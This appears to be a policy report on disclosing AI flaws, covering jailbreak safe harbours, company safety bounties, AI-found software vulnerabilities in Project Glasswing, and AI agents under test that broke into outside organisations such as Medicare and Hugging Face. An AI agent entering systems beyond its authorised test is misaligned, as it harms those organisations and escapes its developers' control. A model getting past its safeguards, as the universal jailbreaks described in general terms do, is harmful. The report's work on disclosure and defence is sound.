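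This answer works well for lawsuits, because a company that promises not to sue careful researchers can still sue everyone else. It works less well for account closures. Once a would-be poisoner has read part of a recipe, a court can't take that knowledge away, and closing his account quickly may be the only way to stop him from getting the rest.

For account access, the proposal therefore includes checks before the test as well as after it. A university or charity could approve its own researchers, give them access under its name and answer for any misuse. Or researchers could register their names, subject and timetable with the company. If its monitoring flagged an account, staff would check whether the researcher belonged to a recognised institution, had kept to the registered plan in their prompts and had followed the disclosure rules. The company could still suspend the account if it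 remained concerned, but would have to tell the institution why. An appeal, ideally to an independent reviewer, might take 30 days.

Registration would deter most casual impostors, but it favours people with an employer to vouch for them. Southen, an artist testing a product he paid for, might not have qualified. The reported British plan to protect only accredited security researchers has the same fault. A company could reduce the problem by requiring registration only for tests on subjects such as biological weapons, where one answer could do great harm. Anyone could then test for copied pictures, bias or bad advice, because someone who wanted to misuse the model would gain little from those tests.

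### The copyright exemption

Some researchers also looked to copyright law for protection. Section 1201 of the US Digital Millennium Copyright Act prohibits bypassing technical locks on copyrighted works. A company might claim that a jailbreak does this, although nobody knows whether a court would agree. Security researchers already had an exemption from section 1201, and a petition filed in 2023 requested another for research into bias in generative AI. Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre (2024), in *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers*, complained that Congress had encouraged companies to protect security research but had not yet done the same for AI safety research.

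The US Copyright Office recommended against the exemption in October 2024, and the Librarian of Congress, who makes the final decision, refused it. The office reasoned that the researchers' difficulties came from companies' control over their own platforms rather than from section 1201, so an exemption would not solve them.

The office had a point, because a company can close an account without relying on copyright law. This strengthens the case for the technical safe harbour, which only the companies can provide. However, an exemption would have removed one possible ground for a lawsuit, and some researchers might have tested more boldly without that threat.

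### A trial, a standard report and a promise companies can adopt

In August 2024, hundreds of people at the DEF CON hacking conference tried out flaw reporting on OLMo, a language model that the Allen Institute for AI had released openly. According to the FLARE-AI paper by Longpre and colleagues, testers received a document stating the model's purpose and the scope of the test, which gave both sides a standard to measure the model against. Testers therefore had to show statistically that the model repeatedly departed from its stated purpose, not just that it had given one strange answer. An independent panel settled disputes.

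The exercise showed that a large group of outsiders can file structured reports when a developer wants to receive them. But OLMo was an easy case because its developer had invited the testers and anyone could download the model. The exercise provides little evidence of how a company would treat an uninvited report about its most profitable product.

The lessons informed *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, a 2025 paper by 34 authors, some of them from Google and Microsoft. Longpre and Appel summarise its proposals in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*. A standard report would identify the system, describe the flaw and how to reproduce it, name the policy it violates and state how often the bad output appears. Companies would publish rules of engagement and promise not to take legal action without evidence that a researcher had broken the rules. A new coordination centre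 would pass each report to every affected company and decide how long to keep a sensitive flaw from the public.

HackerOne launched a standard AI safe harbour for companies to adopt in January 2026. Companies that adopt it agree to treat good-faith research as authorised, refrain from legal action, grant limited exemptions from their terms of service and support researchers if someone else sues them, according to SiliconANGLE's *HackerOne launches Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor* (2026). HackerOne says the safe harbour covers attempts to bypass a model's safety measures as well as tests for unintended output. Companies may not withdraw protection for past work or decide alone whether research was in good faith. The latter restriction corrects a fault that researchers had found in the policies of Meta and Anthropic.

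Companies can choose whether to adopt the promise, and HackerOne switches on only its older safe harbour for security research by default. The promise covers only systems that the adopting company owns or controls. A bank that builds a chatbot on another company's model can authorise tests of its own software, but the model's developer could still close the tester's account.

### One flaw report from start to finish

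FLARE-AI, which Zhu and her colleagues released on 1 July 2026, turns the standard report into an online form. Suppose a nurse in Lisbon asks a chatbot in Portuguese how to soothe an eight-month-old's cough, and it recommends honey. Doctors advise against honey before a child's first birthday because it can cause botulism. When she asks in English, the chatbot warns her of the risk. She asks 200 times in each language, in a new conversation each time, and gets the bad advice 38 times in Portuguese and twice in English. A second company's chatbot makes the same mistake.

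The form begins with three yes-or-no questions.

1. Has the flaw already harmed anyone? She knows of no case, so she answers no.
2. Could somebody with bad intentions use it? She again answers no, and the form leaves out its questions about attackers.
3. Does it involve child sexual abuse material? She answers no. If she had answered yes, the form would have directed her to the proper authorities instead of taking a report, because even possessing or sending the evidence can be a crime.

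Based on her answers, this is a hazard report, meaning the flaw could cause harm but has not yet. She then names both chatbots, their versions, and whether she used a website, an app or a programming interface. Developers told Longpre and colleagues that they need this information, but most existing forms have a field only for the model's name. Her contact details are optional.

Next she selects physical harm and identifies babies as the people at risk. She rates how serious the flaw is for one person and, separately, for society, since a mistake that rarely injures anyone can still matter if millions of parents use the chatbot. She describes the problem and explains how to repeat her test. The form lists the companies' policies so she can mark any the answer may violate, and she states whether she plans to publish. Only six fields are compulsory, but she can fill in up to 30.

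Her figures are the most useful part. The bad advice appeared in 19% of the 200 Portuguese answers, so the true rate is probably between about 14% and 24%. If an employee at the company checks the report by asking the question five times, and each answer is independent, the chance that all five are safe is 0.81⁵, or about 35%. Without her figures, that employee might then close the report as a mistake.

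At the end, the form produces a file that other organisations' software can read and suggests who should receive it, including developers and a database of AI incidents. FLARE-AI does not have to store the report, which makes it a less attractive target for thieves than a central collection of unfixed flaws. At launch, however, it could deliver reports only to the few organisations that had agreed to accept them, so the nurse might still have to send the file to the others herself.

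The 12 reporting systems that Longpre and colleagues compared show the need for a common form. One form had seven fields and another had 53. Only three systems accepted anonymous reports, and only two included a question about whether the finder had already published the flaw, although the people who handle reports said they needed this information to decide what to fix first.

FLARE-AI's designers consulted 49 experts and had security researchers try early versions of the form by reporting real flaws they had found. The designers have not yet shown that the form leads to more reports or faster repairs, and a developer can still ignore a well-organised report. The form could also add to companies' work, because it lets someone send a poor report to ten places with one click.

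### Which companies accept safety reports now

OpenAI has gone furthest in opening a paid channel to the public. In March 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced a Safety Bug Bounty that rewards reports of serious risks of abuse or harm that do not count as security vulnerabilities. It excludes jailbreaks that only make a model use rude language or repeat information anyone could find with a search engine, according to ITPro's *OpenAI is cracking down on AI misuse*. OpenAI may reward reports of other flaws, case by case, if the flaws lead directly to user harm and have a specific remedy. The nurse's report meets the first condition, but she might get nothing if the only remedy is to retrain the model.

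OpenAI and Anthropic run separate programmes with stricter rules for the most dangerous subjects. Both companies are looking for universal jailbreaks, which get past a model's safeguards on a wide range of harmful requests. The table compares these programmes with Anthropic's newer one for its model Fable 5.

| | OpenAI's biological bounty | Anthropic's model safety bounty | Anthropic's Fable 5 cyber programme |
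|---|---|---|---|
| Who can take part | Accepted applicants who sign a non-disclosure agreement | Accepted applicants who sign a non-disclosure agreement | Anyone |
| Reward | $25,000 for the first complete success in the GPT-5.5 round | A sliding scale that Anthropic applies at its own discretion | None |
| What the finder can publish | Nothing without permission | Nothing without permission, even after a fix | Findings, once the finder and Anthropic have agreed on timing |
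| Telling other developers | Not clearly allowed | Not clearly allowed | Allowed |

The terms come from the companies' own pages and from *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026). Both writers test AI models, and Gleave runs FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests them for developers and governments. They know the disclosure channels first-hand, but they also have a professional interest in better ones.

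Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that the other large developers, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), exclude jailbreaks from their vulnerability programmes. Google argues that fixing such problems takes long-term work across several disciplines, and it asks users to report bad answers through the product. When the pair tried this, they could mark an answer as unsafe but could not describe the underlying method, and they got no acknowledgement. SpaceXAI gives an email address for reports about its models. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper used it to report a universal jailbreak, with partly redacted evidence that the model had given instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automatic reply. SpaceXAI may still have acted on the report, but a researcher who hears nothing can't tell whether the company has fixed the flaw, and may decide that publication is the only way to get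 its attention.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest that companies may avoid acknowledging reports because a record of a known danger could help someone sue them later. They offer no direct evidence that this has happened. A lack of staff would explain the silence just as well, though the legal incentive is real. Lawmakers could weaken that incentive by ensuring that a company that ignores a credible warning fares no better in court than one that records the warning and acts on it.

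Secrecy is easier to defend for flaws involving biological weapons than for most others, because a leaked jailbreak could help a murderer before the company blocks it. But the agreements last longer than this danger requires. Katie Moussouris, who created Microsoft's first bug bounty, asks why anyone would sign one "for the privilege of telling an organization what’s wrong with them". Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose a narrower agreement that would keep the prompts and harmful answers secret permanently, but let researchers tell governments and other affected developers at once and describe the problem publicly in general terms after a fix or a set period. This would preserve most of the safety benefit.

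Anthropic already accepts a similar arrangement for cyber flaws in Fable 5. Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute this to outside pressure, since the US government had reportedly suspended access to the model over an alleged cyber jailbreak. The timing fits their explanation, but Anthropic may also be more open about cyber flaws because a program's maker can patch a flaw that a jailbroken model reveals, while no such fix exists for a biological weapon.

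Companies also decide for themselves how serious a jailbreak is, usually by criteria that outsiders can't see, and each would like to say that its model withstood testing. After the Fable 5 suspension, Anthropic began working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a shared scale. Quartz (2026) lists its four measures: how much a jailbreak adds to what an attacker can do, how many kinds of harm it opens up, how easily someone could turn it into a weapon, and how easily others could discover it. A shared scale would make it harder for one company to dismiss what another treats as an emergency. It would work better if an independent expert could hear appeals.

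Legal protection has spread more slowly than rewards. When HackerOne launched its AI safe harbour, neither OpenAI nor Anthropic answered CyberScoop's request for comment. Under its policy for ordinary security flaws, Anthropic supports researchers' right to publish and asks only to coordinate the timing. Those terms are far more generous than those of its model safety bounty. Researchers have to read each programme's terms, because the same company may let them publish one flaw and forbid them to mention another.

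### Publishing a method that works on many models

A researcher who finds a jailbreak that works on several companies' models can't simply wait for a fix before publishing, as she might with a browser bug. One company may block the method within days while another never replies. Even if a developer fixes its model, people who have downloaded the old version can keep using it. If she has to wait until every affected model is safe, she may never be able to publish.

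Secrecy may also protect less than it seems to. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that research by one of them found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four leading models by combining simple techniques that were already public. That supports Schneier's argument that attackers can find flaws on their own. But the argument is weaker for AI models than for software, because a jailbreak may be just text to copy. Publishing a working one helps people who could never have found it, the people a model's safeguards are most likely to stop.

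The danger of disclosing a flaw depends on what the flaw does. The nurse should warn parents immediately, since nobody can use the honey mistake as a weapon and babies are at risk until their parents know about it. But knowing about a method for extracting weapons instructions does almost nothing to help ordinary users protect themselves. Publishing the working prompts before a fix would be very hard to justify, even to shame a company that had ignored the finder.

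A researcher who finds prompts that get past a model's safeguards can put pressure on the developer without releasing them. She could tell all the affected developers on the same day, and send the report to a coordinator such as CERT/CC or a government institute that tests models. If a developer has done nothing after 90 days, she could name the model, say what kind of harm its safeguards fail to prevent and how often they fail, and let an independent expert confirm her findings. Customers and regulators would learn which company had left the weakness open, while attackers would learn that it exists, which most of them already assume. She should keep the prompts to herself as long as the method still works on models that people have downloaded.

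## Project Glasswing and the surge of flaws found by AI

In April 2026, through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave a group of organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, an AI model so good at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities that Anthropic did not plan to release it to the public. The organisations use it to search their own software and open-source software for flaws. Anthropic wanted them to fix these flaws before attackers got a similar model. They soon found far more than people could check or fix. Other developers' models have found more still, which strains a disclosure process designed for a few human finders.

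### What the partners received

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names 11 launch partners, including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access to the model. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in usage credits and gave $4 million in cash to open-source security organisations.

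Mythos Preview is a general-purpose model, and Anthropic attributes its hacking ability to its programming skill. It found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security. The flaw would have let anyone who could connect to a machine running OpenBSD crash it. The model also found a flaw in FFmpeg, which many programs use to play video. Automated tools had run the faulty line of code five million times without detecting the flaw. Anthropic chose these examples, so they are probably not typical, but they show that decades of review and testing had missed serious flaws in important software.

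In a May update, also called *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic reported that about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity vulnerabilities. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150, over ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with an earlier Claude model. Outsiders could not check the overall total because the partners had not yet published most of the details.

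### How Anthropic checks and reports a flaw

Anthropic also searches open-source projects itself. A flaw normally goes through five steps.

1. A Claude model examines a project's code and records each crash or suspected vulnerability as a candidate.
2. One of six outside security firms tries to reproduce the problem. If it is real, the firm rates its severity and writes a report.
3. The report goes privately to the project's maintainers, the people who look after its code. Anthropic states that AI found the flaw and includes a possible patch if it has one.
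4. The maintainers decide whether the flaw needs fixing and, if so, release a patch.
5. Anthropic publishes the details when the disclosure period ends.

Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* keeps a 90-day deadline for flaws reported in 2026 and applies the shorter deadlines of 30 and 45 days to reports sent from 1 January 2027. Anthropic may add 14 days if a maintainer is making progress, and it aims for seven days if attackers are using the flaw. If a maintainer does not answer within 15 days, Anthropic tries to involve an outside coordinator. Anthropic generally waits 30 days after a patch exists before publishing full technical details.

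When Anthropic can't yet reveal a flaw, it publishes a hash of the description so that readers can later check that the published text matches. Readers can't tell from the public list of hashes whether Anthropic has left any findings off it.

Anthropic (2026) gives these totals for its open-source work as of 2 November, and Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines most of them.

| Stage | Number | What the number includes |
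|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 37,966 | Every distinct crash or suspicion, before anyone checks it |
| Reviewed by outside firms | 6,376 | Findings the firms examined by hand |
| Confirmed | 6,009 | Real flaws, including known ones and some that maintainers are unlikely to fix |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 | 1,862 that the firms had checked and 3,225 that went out without that check |
| Patched | 629 | Fixes released, whether or not users have installed them |
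| CVE entries | 230 | Numbers assigned, some of them not yet public |

The firms confirmed 94% of the findings they reviewed. That rate may not hold for all 37,966 candidates, because Anthropic gives priority to those that look most serious and the firms have not examined most of the others. The model's severity ratings are also often too high. By May, reviewers had examined 1,752 flaws it rated high or critical and agreed with the rating for only 62%.

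Nearly two-thirds of the reports reached maintainers without the outside check. Some maintainers prefer this. After Anthropic sent Mozilla a few carefully checked flaws in Firefox, a Mozilla researcher encouraged it to submit everything in bulk. A large organisation with its own security staff may be able to sort such a list faster than a contractor, but a volunteer may not have time to sort it. In November, Anthropic lowered its count of reports after discovering that many were duplicates, which meant some maintainers had spent time reading about the same flaw twice.

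The backlog is growing. In June, Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck, a company that tracks which vulnerabilities attackers use, calculated that Anthropic had sent maintainers 1,596 of its first 23,019 findings in about 60 days. He estimated in *Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger* that sending the whole list would take 2.4 years at that pace. By November, Anthropic had added almost 15,000 candidates but sent only about 3,500 more reports. The comparison is rough because duplicates were removed, but the model clearly finds suspected flaws much faster than people can deal with them.

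### Why 23,000 findings led to one known attack

VulnCheck also checked whether attackers had used the flaws. In *State of Exploitation 1H-2026*, Garrity (2026) counted 126 published CVE entries from Anthropic's more than 23,000 findings. He could confirm that attackers had used only one of the flaws, in Ghost, a program for running websites. He concluded that the evidence so far did not support the alarm about AI-found flaws.

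These figures do not show that the other findings were harmless or false. Nobody had checked most of the 23,000 candidates. A flaw gets a published CVE entry only after somebody has confirmed and reported it, and many flaws were still under embargo. Maintainers can also fix a flaw without publishing a notice. The count of attacks depends on what criminals choose to do and whether anyone notices. If defenders find and patch a flaw first, the absence of attacks may mean the programme worked.

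One attack among 126 entries is also about what one would expect. Garrity combined the flaws Anthropic found with others that researchers attribute to AI, and found that attackers had used 14 of the 1,061, or 1.3%, close to the rate for all vulnerabilities. At that rate, attackers would have used one or two of the 126. More attacks may come to light, since half of the exploited flaws Garrity studied in early 2026 showed no evidence of exploitation until at least 80 days after publication.

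Google's figures cover every published vulnerability, whoever found it. Help Net Security's *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (2026) reports that monthly CVE disclosures rose from 5,045 in January to 10,740 in August. Google saw attackers use only about one in 431 of the vulnerabilities disclosed in 2026. VulnCheck's rate is roughly six times as high, partly because the two companies collect evidence of attacks from different sources, so the rates are not directly comparable.

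Nobody knows how much of the increase comes from AI. CVE entries have no standard label for flaws that AI found, and ITPro's *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing* (2026) says cloud companies often repair such flaws on their own servers without requesting an entry. Both facts make AI's share look smaller than it is. But Project Glasswing cannot explain the whole increase, because Anthropic did not announce it until April. According to Cyber Daily's *AI revolution?* (2026), vulnerability reports across GitHub had already quadrupled between January and March, and the number of people sending them had more than doubled.

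The flaws that AI finds also tend to be more dangerous. Google found that half of those it attributed to AI let an attacker run programs on someone else's computer, compared with 26% of the others. That may be because researchers point AI at critical software. Attackers were using one AI-found flaw in BeyondTrust's remote-access software within four days of the flaw's publication. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI-Found Vulnerabilities More Likely to Enable RCE, Google Says* (2026), Google treats such attacks as an early sign rather than an established trend.

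### Eleven reports of one flaw

Coordinated disclosure works best when the person who reports a flaw is the only one who knows about it. Himanshu Anand found a flaw that let anyone buy goods from an online shop for free, but ten others had already reported it in the previous six weeks. The Decoder quotes a staff member who sorts such reports as saying that once one person finds a flaw with an AI tool, nearly identical reports follow within days.

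The earlier rediscovery formula shows how quickly such a flaw stops being secret. After the first person reported it, ten more did so in about 42 days, a rate of 87 a year. If finders arrive independently and at a steady rate, the chance that none arrives in a year, 1 − *r*, is e^(−87), or practically zero. The chance of rediscovery within *T* days is then

1 − e^(−10*T*/42),

which gives a 21% chance of rediscovery within one day, 81% within a week and 99.9% within 30 days. For a flaw like this, even the 30-day deadline that Project Zero plans for 2028 would be far too long.

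But Anand wrote about this flaw because so many people had found it, and a researcher who reports a flaw that nobody else finds wouldn't have that reason to write about it. An online shop is also easy to test, and people using similar AI tools are likely to notice the same things at the same time, so their discoveries were probably not independent.

One such case barely changes the average. Suppose one flaw in a hundred is like the shop's and each of the other 99 has a 6% chance of being rediscovered within a year. The average chance of rediscovery within 90 days is then 2.5%, compared with 1.5% if all hundred had the lower rate. A researcher needs to know how common the easily found flaws are to set a deadline, but nobody has published a reliable figure. She can still treat several reports of the same flaw as a reason to hurry.

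### Patches that reveal the flaw

Attackers can find the flaw a patch fixes by comparing the old code with the new. Working out how to exploit it used to take skilled people days, which gave users some time to update. Anand used a language model to help him turn newly released security patches for React, a popular tool for building websites, into a working exploit in 30 minutes.

AI has made quick exploitation possible in some cases but has not yet made it more common overall. Google suspects that AI helps attackers exploit n-days. By Garrity's count, the median time from publication to evidence of exploitation fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 in the first half of 2026. However, he also found that attackers used about 200 newly published flaws within 31 days, almost the same number as in 2024 and 2025, even though many more flaws were available.

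In late April 2026, a team called Xint Code published Copy Fail, a Linux flaw it had found with an hour-long AI scan. A very short program could use the flaw to take full control of a machine running almost any version of Linux released since 2017. Iranian attackers were using it to hijack servers within days, which left hardly any time to prepare.

A week later, the researcher Hyunwoo Kim agreed a five-day embargo with Linux distributors so that they could prepare patches for another flaw, Dirty Frag. The embargo broke within hours because other people had independently discovered and published the same type of vulnerability. No distributor had a patch ready, and Microsoft confirmed attacks within 24 hours.

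An embargo binds only the people who join it, so this could happen without any of them breaking a promise, and Kim could not have prevented the publication by choosing more trustworthy partners. Copy Fail may have led others to search for similar flaws, though The Decoder's account doesn't establish this or show that they used AI. The distributors needed a temporary protection ready to release on the first day if the secret came out.

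### The people who have to fix the flaws

IT Brew's *PHP vulnerability shows need for open-source maintenance* points out that many open-source programs depend on a single volunteer or a small group. AI has increased the number of reports these maintainers receive, many of which are wrong. Anyone can get a convincing description of a flaw from a chatbot in a few minutes, but a maintainer may need hours to confirm that the flaw doesn't exist. Bounties make this worse, because people who send many careless reports may still earn money if one is right.

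Even a leading model can waste a maintainer's time. Mythos labelled five vulnerabilities as confirmed in curl, a free program for transferring data, but curl's maintainer, Daniel Stenberg, found only one valid, according to AppSec Adventures' *The First CVE Wave* (2026). If each finding had the 94% chance of being real that Anthropic's figures suggest, the chance of so few being valid would be less than 1 in 10,000. Stenberg was probably applying a stricter standard than the outside firms, which count some flaws that a maintainer would not fix. His standard matters more to curl's users because he decides what gets fixed.

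Genuine reports can overwhelm maintainers too. Several told Anthropic that they were short of capacity, and some asked it to slow down. In May, a serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average. The 5,087 reports sent by November went to 680 projects, an average of about seven and a half each. A maintainer who patched that many one at a time, at two weeks each, would need 15 weeks, longer than the 90-day deadline. Some flaws take less time, and a team can work on several at once, but the larger projects have probably received many more than seven reports.

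Silvanovich observed that volunteers took no more than 30 days to fix almost every flaw Project Zero reported in 2026. That can be true even though Anthropic has counted only 629 patches for its findings, because Project Zero sent each project only a few reports. Anthropic's count is also low because it has not detected some fixes and maintainers have only just received some of its reports.

The PHP Foundation's *A guide for PHP project maintainers* (2026) says that "a report is not a breach" to reassure people who have never handled a security report. This is sound advice for a first report, but it will not help a volunteer with 50 more to review.

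### Shorter deadlines or ready-made fixes

Anand wants researchers to push for shorter deadlines and vendors to treat every critical flaw as an emergency. A company can respond by moving paid staff from other work, but a volunteer project usually has nobody to move. For that project, a shorter deadline may only mean that more of its flaws become public before it can fix them.

Anthropic's policy partly allows for this, since the company tries to agree a manageable pace with a project before sending it many reports. But the deadline starts only when Anthropic sends a report, so a flaw it is holding back has no deadline. This gives maintainers some relief but leaves their users exposed to anyone else who finds the flaw. Anthropic also has to protect a growing collection of unfixed flaws, much like the one that critics fear European governments will build up. It could reduce the danger by telling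 each project how many serious findings are waiting and letting the maintainer choose which part of the code to hear about first.

Finders can reduce maintainers' work by supplying fixes. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* describes a programme in which security engineers check AI findings before they reach maintainers, then help to write and test the patches. In the first week, engineers from the security firm Trail of Bits found hundreds of bugs and sent 64 proposed code changes to 19 projects, according to the firm's *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026). That is a good start, but it also shows that bugs arrive faster than fixes even when dozens of specialists help.

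A maintainer still has to read a patch from a stranger, because a careless patch can break the program or leave a similar flaw nearby unfixed, and a malicious one can add a new flaw. But reviewing a good patch usually takes less time than writing one. Companies can move faster when they patch their own code. Anthropic says its customers used a Claude tool to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks, largely because they did not have to go through volunteer maintainers.

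For volunteer projects, supplying fixes is therefore better than shortening deadlines, and AI companies should help pay for the review. Anthropic donated $4 million, a small sum beside the $100 million in credits that partners could spend on finding more flaws.

### OpenAI's plan and the PHP embargo

In June 2025, OpenAI published a policy for reporting flaws in other organisations' software (*Scaling coordinated vulnerability disclosure*, 2025). It proposed a fuller process in October 2026 for critical flaws in widely used software. Zorz describes the five stages of this process in *AI-found bugs are expected to rise* (2026).

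1. Maintainers, researchers and technical partners confirm the flaw, then build and test a fix. They also use AI models to look for ways round it.
2. Organisations that can protect many users get a head start. A hosting company might test a temporary protection, for example.
3. The group brings in governments.
4. Once the fix is settled, the maintainers tell more distributors and operators.
5. After the patch comes out, the group publishes guidance and helps people install it.

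The maintainers decide who learns about a flaw early. They consider whether an organisation can protect others, how much time it needs and whether it can keep the flaw secret. Each participant should get only the details its work requires, and the group should change the timetable if the flaw leaks or attackers start using it.

The plan grew out of two flaws in PHP, a programming language that runs about 70% of websites. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says ChatGPT Sol helped uncover critical PHP flaws* (2026) reports that the PHP Foundation had known about an underlying problem since 2024 but had not worked out how to exploit it. On 11 August, a researcher at the security firm Calif found a way using an OpenAI model, and OpenAI's researchers reached the same result that day. Another security firm, Wiz, reported its independent findings on 24 August, according to Xataka's *Los fallos críticos de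 PHP acaban de hacerse públicos*.

The fix required major changes to PHP and came out on 21 October, 71 days after Calif discovered the flaw. A strict 30-day deadline would have made the details public almost six weeks before the fix. This is a strong argument for letting maintainers ask for more time when a fix is unusually difficult, as Anthropic's policy does.

The embargo lasted most of those 71 days but failed at the end. On 20 October, information about the flaws began to circulate online, and Calif released a demonstration video by mistake. The next morning, before the embargo ended, a company called Chainguard published software containing the fix. Infosecurity Magazine's *PHP2Shell Exploitation Attempt Detected Four Days Before Disclosure* reports that Amazon had recorded an attempt to exploit the flaws on 17 October, before any of these events. Somebody may have leaked the details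 earlier, or an attacker may have found the flaws independently.

Akamai's *TLP Is Not a Suggestion* blames companies and researchers who used early access to be first with the news. Akamai sells security services and competes with some of those companies, but it is right that publicity gives participants a reason to disclose too early. OpenAI's second and fourth stages would let in more such participants, so maintainers could reasonably exclude anyone who had broken an earlier embargo.

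The early warning may have limited the damage. Cloudflare, a company that filters traffic for many websites, helped prepare protections in advance and later saw millions of attempts to use the flaws. Confirmed break-ins have been much rarer. Hacktron's *PHP2Shell & October’s critical CVEs, two weeks on* describes one campaign that took over 24 firewalls, including two at an organisation affiliated with the US government. The low number does not prove that the preparations worked, because the flaws are also hard to exploit, and an attack that works on one server often fails on the next.

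OpenAI also asks whether governments or operators should use a vulnerability to repair machines they own or have permission to manage but can no longer log in to. Such a repair would at least have the owner's consent. OpenAI's longer-term idea is a system that continuously scans the internet and either warns the owners of vulnerable sites or patches the sites itself. Patching a stranger's site without asking would mean breaking into it, and a bad patch could take down a clinic's booking system. Warnings would avoid both problems, but some owners would ignore them.

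### Who should hold these models

The case for restricting a model like Mythos Preview is that the same skill helps maintainers find flaws and thieves exploit them. Maintainers who get the model a few months earlier can fix some flaws before thieves can use it to look for them. Hacktron's tests on the PHP flaws give this some support. The leading models adapted an attack to a new target within hours, while the open models Hacktron tested, which anyone can download, never did. Hacktron expects the gap to narrow, so early access is useful only if maintainers fix flaws quickly.

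Restricting access to a model can only briefly keep its skill from spreading. Anthropic said in May that other companies would soon have equally capable models, and that public models could already find large numbers of vulnerabilities. Restricting access also doesn't prevent accidents during the developer's own tests, which the next section describes.

Project Glasswing can benefit many people outside it, because a flaw that the partners fix in Linux disappears for everyone who installs the update, so it makes sense to start with software that millions of people rely on. But the launch partners were mostly large technology companies, which already had the best security staff. A small company that sells clinic software got no head start, and attackers may turn to it once the bigger targets are harder to enter. Anthropic let open-source maintainers apply for access, but a maintainer who lacks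 time to read reports may not have time to run another search.

Confidentiality increased the advantage. Partners at first agreed, at their own request, not to share their findings outside the programme, according to an Anthropic spokeswoman's statement quoted by Tech Brew. Anthropic later relaxed the terms. The Next Web's *Project Glasswing partners can now share Mythos findings beyond the programme* says that regulators had privately objected to a closed programme that left out most financial supervisors. A bank that learns of a flaw in software its rivals also use should tell the software's maker at once, and the maker should warn the other banks.

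Access has since widened. On 6 October, Anthropic announced three levels of access that security professionals can apply for, with the Glasswing partners moving into one of them. OpenAI has promised $1 billion in subsidised access to its security tools for under-resourced organisations that protect essential services, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Urges Immediate Patching of Critical PHP Flaws*. Subsidised access will help a hospital only if it has someone who can act on the results.

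AI companies still choose who gets access, and they may favour large customers without intending to. A government could choose instead, but its intelligence agencies might prefer to leave some flaws unfixed. Anthropic has suggested that an independent body with members from companies and governments might eventually be best suited to run this kind of work. Such a body could give priority to maintainers of the most widely used software, whether or not they can pay, and hear appeals from applicants it rejects. In the meantime, AI companies could publish their criteria for each level of access and the number of applicants they refuse.

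## AI agents under test that entered real organisations

In 2026, AI agents that developers were training or testing entered computer systems without the owners' consent. A developer can authorise an attack on its own machines, as Microsoft does for its red team, but not on anyone else's. No developer seems to have wanted its agents to do this. The debate is mostly about what testers owe to outsiders whose systems a test might reach, and how soon testers must tell them if it does.

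By early October, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations worldwide about security incidents involving its agents, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. Few of these incidents have public dates.

### Who knew, and when

The Medicare dates below come mainly from documents tabled in the Australian parliament in November, which Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) sets out as a timeline. Most of the other dates come from the companies.

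| Who was entered | Whose test | Entry | Developer knew | Victim told | Public learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare statistics portal, Australia | OpenAI | 19 June | By 12 August | Email sent 10 September, read 11 September | By 24 September |
| Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data | OpenAI | 11–13 July | 20 July | Found the intrusion itself; date OpenAI told it of its role unknown | Intrusion 16 July, OpenAI's role 21 July |
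| Three organisations | Anthropic, with Irregular | From April | 24 July | Notices sent 27 July, one organisation not yet reached by 30 July | 30 July |
| A website | OpenAI, with Irregular | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Early August |
| A company | Meta, with Irregular | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | 5 August |
| Unknown | Google, with Irregular | May | Unknown | Unknown | September |
| Crime-statistics database, New South Wales | OpenAI | Unknown | Unknown | Within 48 hours, OpenAI says | By 6 October |

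Meta admitted on 5 August that one of its AI models had hacked another company during testing, Claims Journal's *Meta AI Model Hacks Another Company During Testing* (2026) reports. Irregular, a security firm that runs hacking tests for AI developers, blamed the same fault in the test environment that Anthropic had disclosed the week before, according to Digital Trends' *Meta confirms its AI hacked another company's system*.

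Hugging Face discovered its intruder without help. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) announced the break-in and said the company had reported it to law enforcement. Hugging Face did not yet know whose agents were responsible. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether OpenAI's data was affected. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, reports that an internal alert on 19 July led OpenAI to evidence against its own agents a day later.

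The Medicare case took far longer. OpenAI took 54 days to notice the entry and another 29 to send an email. Accounts differ by a day on when the agent got in and when OpenAI found out, probably because of the time difference. The email went to an address for tip-offs from the public, where staff found it almost 36 hours later. They confirmed the vulnerability on 15 September, and the prime minister's office heard about it nine days after the email arrived. The Australian side was also slow, but OpenAI was responsible for most of the delay.

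### Waiting for the facts

At the hearing in Sydney on 6 October, Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, said the company had waited to speak to those affected because it wanted to understand more first. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports that he also said staff had seen it as a technical matter and looked for technical people to tell. The deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, had met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about a week before the email, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*.

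OpenAI's email reads much like a researcher's report of a flaw. It described a "security vulnerability", explained what the model had been able to read, and offered evidence. Such reports often give the vendor weeks to write a patch, but an intrusion has already happened, and keeping it secret from the owner protects nobody. The owner has to check what the intruder touched, change passwords and search its own logs, which it may soon delete.

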